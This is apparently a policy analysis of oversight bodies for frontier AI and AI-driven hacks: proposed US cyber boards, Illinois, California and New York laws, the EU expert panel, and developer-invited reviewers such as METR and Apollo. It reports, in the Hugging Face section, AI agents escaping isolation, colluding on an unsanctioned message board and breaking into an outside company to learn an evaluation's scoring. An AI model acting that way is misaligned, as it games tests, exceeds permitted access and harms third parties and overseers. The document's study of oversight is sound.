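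In his testimony, Herr distinguished a board's independence in how it investigates from its independence in choosing what to investigate. Congress can deal with the two separately. The Microsoft review suggests that this board had a good deal of independence in how it investigated. To strengthen its independence in choosing cases, Herr proposed tying the choice to clear, public criteria, which the board would regularly review along with the cases it had picked. Miller's group also wanted published criteria. Companies and their critics could then at least see when DHS passed over an incident that met them.

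Wheeler wanted an independent civilian agency with subpoena power. She would not have given that power to the existing Board, because its industry members could have used it against competitors and its officials could have used it to regulate indirectly. In *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, she also argued for investigating major past incidents. This would suit a board that chose its own cases, because officials dealing with a current emergency have little reason to refer an old incident, even if the board could learn more from it.

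After AI agents run by several companies broke into outside systems, two bills in late 2026 took up parts of these ideas. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create an independent board of five members, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board could issue subpoenas and would investigate attacks, near misses and gaps in federal oversight. Investigating those gaps would directly address Wyden's concern, because the board would have to examine the government's own failures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, people could also report near misses anonymously. In its Log4j review, the old Board had recommended examining a reporting system for cyber safety.

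Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November. The bill is more explicit about who chooses the incidents. The new board would sit inside CISA but could open an investigation only by majority vote, using set criteria for selecting incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the criteria would be public.

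A vote would move the choice from the Secretary to the members, which is an improvement, but a majority could still decline an awkward case. Much would depend on who appointed the members and whether they could be dismissed as easily as the last ones. If the board also had to investigate a short list of incidents, it would find it harder to avoid such cases, and members could still vote to examine a flaw like Log4j that hadn't yet caused a disaster.

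*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Markey's party won majorities in both houses in November 2026. That should improve his bill's chances in the new Congress, but either bill would normally still need the signature of President Trump, whose administration dismissed the last board.

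## Review of frontier AI developers required or enabled by law

The cyber boards that members of Congress proposed in late 2026 would investigate an AI-driven hack after it happened. Illinois, California, New York and the European Union already have laws that can bring in outsiders earlier, while a frontier AI developer is still deciding how to test, use or release a model. Of the three states, only Illinois requires the developer to hire an outside reviewer.

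These laws provide for both audits against a company's own commitments and open-ended safety reviews. Suppose a company commits to restricting any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. An auditor can confirm that the company ran its test, that the model stayed below the threshold and that the right executive approved the release. A reviewer free to choose what to examine could also ask whether the novices in the test had enough time, or why nobody tested whether the model could break into a hospital's computers.

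### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Illinois bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of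 damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Each year, a company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Releasing a model requires only a transparency report, not an audit. The company writes this report itself and publishes it no later than the release.

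The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. These rules prevent the most direct ways of buying a favorable report. But the Act does not require the state to approve the auditor or the company to change auditors periodically, so a company can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

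The auditor has broad formal access, which covers "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are sensible for files that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor who can't copy a test log will have trouble showing it to a specialist elsewhere.

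The state is entitled to see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices may ask for access to the report, but the company can redact that version too. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given that state's attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex.

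The auditor must describe any material deviations from section 10, explain them and give any recommendations for improving compliance. The company must publish all this, subject to redactions, but it has no duty to answer the recommendations. By contrast, if an employee who works on catastrophic risk anonymously reports a serious danger through the company's internal process, the company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done.

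The attorney general can also seek a penalty if a company skips the audit or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

### How far an Illinois auditor can go

Most of the audit's questions come from the company's own framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the company's internal use of its models, but it doesn't set any of the thresholds. The audit could discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises three tests and runs them all has complied, while one that runs nine of ten promised tests has deviated from its framework. A company may also weaken its framework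 mid-year if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

An audit of this kind is still worth having, because without one outsiders have to take a company's word that it follows its published policy, or wait for a leak. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

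The text also gives a determined auditor some room to go beyond the framework. The report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people with real power to implement them. More importantly, section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Since the audit covers compliance with the whole section, an auditor could arguably examine the evidence for a company's public claim that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. The ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would have to show more than an honest mistake.

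Auditors will probably not read their task so broadly. The Act neither forbids nor requires an auditor to report a danger that the framework ignores, and such a report would annoy the client, who chooses next year's auditor. The US reactor safety committee could raise core meltdown in the 1960s partly because the designers it was criticising did not appoint its members.

Companies also had some influence over the audit's questions before the bill passed. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. The amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, a group called Secure AI and the frontier AI developer Anthropic. Legislators had good reason to consult a developer, since its engineers know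 which records exist and what an outsider could realistically check. But this meant that a company that may face the audit helped decide what it would include.

The annual audit requirement may not survive in its present form. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks it may leave the Illinois law more exposed than the other states' laws to a federal challenge. If federal rules come to require substantially equivalent audits and incident reports, the Act also allows the state to let companies comply with those instead.

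### Recognised reviewers in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already required large developers to publish and follow a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither that act nor New York's law requires an independent audit. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two more bills, which regulate the reviewers but don't require any company to use one.

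The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines these as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. Assessing risks is broader than checking compliance, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so a designated organisation could carry out something close to an open-ended safety review.

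An organisation could review a company's AI only if the company invited it. Under section 8898.4, no one has to engage such an organisation, or undergo an audit, as a condition of developing or operating AI. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework". The company chooses the organisation, and together they agree on the questions and what the reviewer may see. The law does not give the reviewer a right of access or require the company to answer.

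A company might volunteer to pay for a review so that it can later show a judge it took care. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. But companies that expect a good report have the most reason to ask for one, so the share of reviewed models with a serious flaw could easily be lower than in a random sample.

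Under SB 813, each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its standards, methods, governance and funding. The report need not include findings about particular models. If the organisation found a client's model dangerous, it would not have to tell anyone outside the client company.

The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts these audits must register with the state. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must report whether the company followed any of its own safety protocols that fall within the audit's scope. The company decides whether to have an audit unless another law requires it.

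AB 1405 requires the auditor to list anything within the scope that it did not assess, along with material gaps in the evidence or access it received. Other review schemes could usefully copy this provision, because it helps readers distinguish a clean result from a lack of assessment or evidence. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The rules on auditor independence became weaker in one respect as the bill advanced. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. The law does prohibit auditors from evaluating their own work, and it prohibits a firm from assigning anyone who held a material role at the audited company in the subject of the audit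 during the previous 12 months.

### Disclosure to a state office in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

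The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as Illinois and requires much the same framework, which must explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, its transparency report must also state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It seems that a company could lawfully report no involvement without giving a reason, whereas the refer-or-explain rule for new drugs requires the FDA to give a reason for not consulting a committee.

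Large developers must send a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. The office must review these incident reports and may review those submitted by the public. Illinois has similar reporting rules for developers.

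This arrangement gives a regulator regular information but not independent advice. The office mostly sees what companies choose to put in their summaries, and it has no outside committee to flag anything odd in them. The office could become more demanding because it has the authority to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For now, the RAISE Act provides for neither an audit nor an open-ended review.

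### The European scientific panel

The European Union has the closest equivalent to an advisory safety committee for frontier AI. Article 68 of its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel's subjects include systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

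The scientific panel under the EU AI Act can raise concerns on its own initiative. Under Article 90 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can raise a danger that the developer's safety policy does not cover.

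The Commission largely decides what happens next. After informing a board of representatives from the member states, it "may" use its powers to assess the matter, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model, but Article 90 does not oblige it to investigate. The panel also depends on the Commission for information from developers. Under Article 91, the panel can make a reasoned request for information it needs, and the Commission may then ask the developer for it. An expert who suspects a problem therefore has to persuade officials twice, first to get the evidence and then to get an investigation. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a much stronger statutory right to information, though officials have recently found ways to obstruct that too.

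The Commission also appoints the experts. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on qualified alerts to monitor models until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But it appointed the 60 experts only on 1 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so the panel had no members to send alerts for about ten of the twelve months they were meant to cover.

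Members serve renewable two-year terms. During that time they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Most work in academia.

According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. This shows that the panel can take up an urgent subject within a few months of its appointment. It is unclear whether, by late 2026, the panel had also sent any qualified alerts, which are formal, reasoned documents about particular models.

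| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers outside review | The calendar, once a year from 2028 | The company's decision to hire a reviewer | Nothing | A request from officials, or the panel's own suspicion |
| Who picks the reviewer | The company | The company | No reviewer required | The European Commission |
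| Who sets the questions | The Act and the company's framework | The company and the reviewer, within state standards | Not applicable | Officials, or the panel itself for an alert |
| Raising other matters | Not forbidden, but not asked for | Depends on the contract | Not applicable | Yes, by qualified alert |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Depends on the contract | Not applicable | Through the Commission |
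| Duty to answer | None, though the company must publish the report | None | Not applicable | Commission may investigate |

### What changes without a licence application

The reactor and drug committees could review a company's application before the regulator decided on it. Under the state laws, a developer needs no permission to release a frontier model, so legislators who wanted to copy the mandatory review of reactors would have no application to send to a committee and no official decision to delay until the committee gave its advice. The Illinois auditor's advice goes first to the company that built the model, which alone decides whether to release it.

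Where no licence is required, the objection that mandatory review holds up applicants does not apply. An Illinois audit takes money and staff time, but it does not delay releases, because the company can release models during the audit.

An audit that avoids delaying releases may come too late to help. Suppose a company releases a model at the start of every February, May, August and November, and its auditor begins work each January. The four models will have been in use for 11, 8, 5 and 2 months when the audit starts, or six and a half months on average. If the audit takes two months and the company publishes the report a month later, the public will read about the February model 14 months after its release, when the company has already released four newer models.

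An annual date has advantages, though. The auditor can look for patterns in a whole year's records, and a developer that expects this has a reason to keep records honestly all year. A review on a fixed date also covers models that the company uses internally and never releases. A review triggered by release would miss these models, and some of the worst accidents could happen during testing or internal use.

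Review triggered by release also depends on someone deciding what counts as a new model. Reactor designers change a plant occasionally and through formal amendments, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards after release, perhaps several times in a month. The Illinois and New York laws require a new transparency report when a model is "substantially modified", but the company decides whether a modification is large enough, using a process described in its own framework. A fixed annual audit at least gives an outsider a chance to check whether the company has classified large changes as small.

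Expertise is a harder problem. NRC and FDA staff examine each application before a committee sees it, so the committee is checking work the staff have already done. In Illinois, the auditor may be the first outsider to read a developer's safety file in full. The people best able to judge that file often work, or recently worked, for the developer or one of its competitors.

Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's sponsor in the House, told Rewind 93.5 that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* cautions that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Both may be right, because the work requires different skills. An accounting firm can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and recorded the results. Judging whether the tests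 would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities takes a specialist, and if specialists are scarce, auditors will tend to focus on whether the tests were run.

Strict rules on conflicts of interest can make the shortage worse. The European panel excludes anyone with a current job or contract at a provider. Illinois bans financial interests between the auditing firm and the developer, but only requires the audit report to disclose the conflicts of individual team members. This looser rule could let in a former employee who knows where to find embarrassing files, but also one who still owns shares in the company. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost relevant experience when some members had to step aside from its Microsoft review.

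### The expert commission that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 813, from January 2026, would have created a permanent state body called the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a version of the commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors. Auditors would have used the minimum standards to test whether an AI system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced standards to test whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. The commission would also have set the criteria for designating independent verification organisations.

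This would have given public officials a strong influence over how reviews were framed. Auditors using the advanced standards could have judged a company against the best current practice instead of its own promises, so a company would no longer have gained an advantage by promising little. But the commission's main task was to write questions for other reviewers. The analysis doesn't describe the commission as a counterpart to the reactor committee, which examined particular designs and wrote a public letter about each.

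The final law requires the Government Operations Agency to write the criteria with help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Competitors may be willing to expose weaknesses in each other's methods, but they also share an interest in standards they can all meet.

Senator Markey's bill for a federal board on AI-driven hacks defines the board's agenda more explicitly, but it would still leave out a model that looked dangerous but had not yet been involved in an incident. A committee meant to examine such models would need a different trigger for review, such as a developer's plan to start a very large training run or a test result above an agreed threshold. Legislators would also have to decide who checks that the developer has reported the trigger honestly.

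## Boards and outside reviewers set up by AI developers

The audits that Illinois requires do not begin until 2028, so in 2026 most outside scrutiny of American frontier AI developers came from reviewers the developers had invited. An AI developer can often choose its reviewers, write their questions, and limit what they read and publish, whereas a drug company can't pick the committee that hears its application or write that committee's questions. The AI developer is also the subject of the review and the recipient of the advice.

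### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after it began training a new frontier model (OpenAI, 2024). The committee made recommendations to the company's full board. One of its first four members was Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he would have helped to judge his own decisions. Later that year the company made the committee an independent oversight committee of the board, without Altman and chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

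Under the arrangements OpenAI described then, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee oversees launches "along with the full board" and, unlike an advisory committee, can delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns. It is unclear from this wording whether the committee could stop a release that the rest of the board wanted. Fortune (2025) described the power more simply, as authority to halt a release the committee finds unsafe.

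The weaker point is how matters reach the committee. Management has to decide which releases are "major", and the briefing covers the evaluations that the company ran. The committee also oversees the processes behind model development, so it could presumably ask about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it would first have to know about the model.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when regulators in California and Delaware included its oversight in their agreements with OpenAI. Outsiders still can't judge its record, because Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

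### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much more detailed rules. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models Anthropic has released and some it uses internally, and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify their risks.

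Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The second condition makes sense, because anybody can review a report whose public version omits nothing important. The first is narrower than it sounds, because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A report on a model that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, but had not crossed that threshold, would not require outside review.

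Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of a report and to veto the choice of reviewers. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose the company's directors. These powers are real checks on management, but Anthropic's board needs only to consult the Trust before amending the policy, much as the NRC could rewrite the rules that let its reactor committee choose subjects.

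Anthropic picks the reviewers, subject to that veto. They must understand how safety tests can mislead, and they must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. The policy says a reviewer's revenue and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Each section of the report goes to at least one reviewer, with redactions only where the law or the company's legal rights require them. The reviewers are entitled to the report but not to the data behind it, and Anthropic says only that it expects to spend "some time" answering their questions.

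Reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with Anthropic and what would reduce the risks further. They also judge the redactions, including whether the hidden material bears on those disagreements. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic separately commissions a narrower audit about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's procedures.

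Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so their advice can improve the next decision more easily than the one they are reading about. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. The section on external review doesn't say that the company must answer the reviewers' recommendations, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

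### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. A reviewer can thus accept a company's conclusion and still tell the public that the safety margin may be thinner than the company believed.

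METR did that review as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

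METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

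The estimate matters for the agenda as well as for the risk. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the pace of progress to double, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. METR's central estimate is almost exactly a doubling. But the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Measured against a faster baseline, progress would fall short of doubling. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the threshold has been met, but the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic, and the decision helps determine whether outside review becomes compulsory.

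Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than a report with undisclosed redactions, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

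Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is strong when the danger under review is the speed of AI development. But both reasons support withholding the same facts, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

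### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, METR published the findings of its "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI and Redwood Research, another outside group, published reports the same day.

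METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked and less at stealing the answers. Securing the answers would not remove the reason for an attack of that kind.

In this case, the incident determined the subject. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI could have kept outside investigators away, but by then it could hardly have kept the attack off the public agenda. If the agents had misbehaved only inside OpenAI's own systems, no outside victim could have reported it, and the public would have depended on the company to disclose it. One possible remedy is to have evaluators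 already working inside the company.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack, among other incidents, when he called on the industry to slow down on 12 September. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wanted independent evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, so that they could report incidents, check whether a company follows its safety practices and examine a model's alignment during training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

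A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. McCandlish has said this arrangement is separate from the study of research speed, which began before the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

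The ban on sharing details of the model architecture exists partly because evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

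Broad access changes who can set the agenda, even without a written rule. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment. A METR evaluator may therefore hear in casual conversation about a strange training run that they didn't know to ask about, just as the staff of the US nuclear weapons safety board used to get leads from routine calls.

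Other outside evaluators have weaker rights at Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, one of the gravest risks. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings doesn't cover this review for now, though the company has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

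On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company gives them source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models as each evaluation requires. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The criticism seems fair, because access based on need works well for answering a question the parties have already agreed on but gives assessors fewer chances to discover a better question.

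Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

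The attestation rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. But it is most restrictive when an outsider most needs an employee's account, such as when a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting and nobody wrote it down.

| Arrangement | Who picks the subject | What the reviewers see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Management brings major releases | Briefings on safety evaluations | Its proceedings are confidential |
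| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, or the Trust by request | Report with only legally necessary redactions | Any findings, without confidential details |
| METR team inside Anthropic | METR appears to have wide latitude | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Findings, with redactions it can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic chose the chapter | Limited access | Only what Anthropic approves |
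| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims about scheming | What the evaluation needs | Two reports, with redactions and the attestation rule |

### Testing what the developer claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI starts from four such claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

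A claim such as "Models have not attempted subversion" gives the evaluator a definite target. One good counterexample would refute it, so a company that agrees to have it tested is taking a risk. The method also makes it hard for the company to answer a bad result by saying that the evaluators looked at the wrong thing.

The developer controls the agenda if it decides which claims to make. It could claim that its monitoring catches scheming without saying whether anyone reads the alerts at weekends. Evaluators could test that claim perfectly and still miss the fact that alerts go unread at weekends. They would do better if they could also name a claim that the developer should be able to support, and report any refusal to make it. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their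 findings have little influence on decisions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

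The accord could still matter, since a public promise to a president is awkward to abandon. But Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with external "auditors or evaluators". Either an accountant checking that a company followed its own procedures or six researchers with access to training runs might satisfy that. OpenAI has presented its four November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and it already had a board committee on safety. A company can therefore go some way towards complying through arrangements it would have made anyway.

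In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators. A statute could stop a company from removing its evaluators after an unwelcome report, which neither the accord nor a private contract reliably does. How well this worked would depend largely on whether the law also let someone other than the company choose the evaluators.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the research on board design

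For years, Meta has funded the Oversight Board through a trust. The Board judges content decisions, such as whether Facebook was right to remove a post, not the safety of AI models. Users can appeal to the Board and Meta can refer cases, but the Board's charter lets it choose which cases to hear. Its ruling on an individual post binds Meta, while its wider policy recommendations are advice that Meta must answer publicly.

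Even so, the Board has depended on Meta for facts. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven. Later that year the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts an extra layer of review. By then, journalists had exposed how large the system was. The Board could choose among thousands of appeals, but none would have described cross-check, because users didn't know it existed.

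Appeals also work better for posts than for models. People whose posts disappear know it and have a reason to complain. Nobody outside a developer is in that position when a model behaves oddly during training, so a similar board for model safety would need employees or embedded evaluators to bring it cases.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The paper doesn't list who brings matters to the board as a separate choice, but the board's responsibilities largely determine it. Management will bring releases to a board that oversees them, while a board that reviews how the company manages risk can start work without waiting for a product. The paper also suggests that a board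 could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, which would let employees add matters that management had left off the agenda.

The newer arrangements only partly use that last idea. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, but the reports go to people inside the company or, if they concern the officer who runs the policy, to a member of its board. In October METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately. That would be an easy improvement, because an employee can often quickly tell evaluators which files are worth reading.

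### Company choice against reviewer choice

Speed is a good argument for letting companies choose. Anthropic had evaluators at work within about five weeks of its September pledge, and OpenAI signed its agreements in just over nine weeks. Illinois's compulsory audits are more than a year away. When models change every few months, an imperfect review this autumn may prevent more harm than a well-designed one in two years.

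Confidentiality also justifies some company control over outside review, mainly over who the reviewers are and what they may disclose, but it isn't enough to justify letting the company choose the questions. A developer has good reason not to give details of its training methods to a reviewer whom it didn't choose and who may soon work for a rival. Staff will probably speak more freely to people their employer has vetted. The nuclear weapons board must by law keep some of what it reads secret, yet it still chooses its own subjects.

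Company choice has not made the reviewers compliant. METR contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. The second finding is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and investors may not mind hearing that its models are improving twice as fast. A harder test would be a finding that also hurt the company commercially, such as that a finished model was not safe enough to sell.

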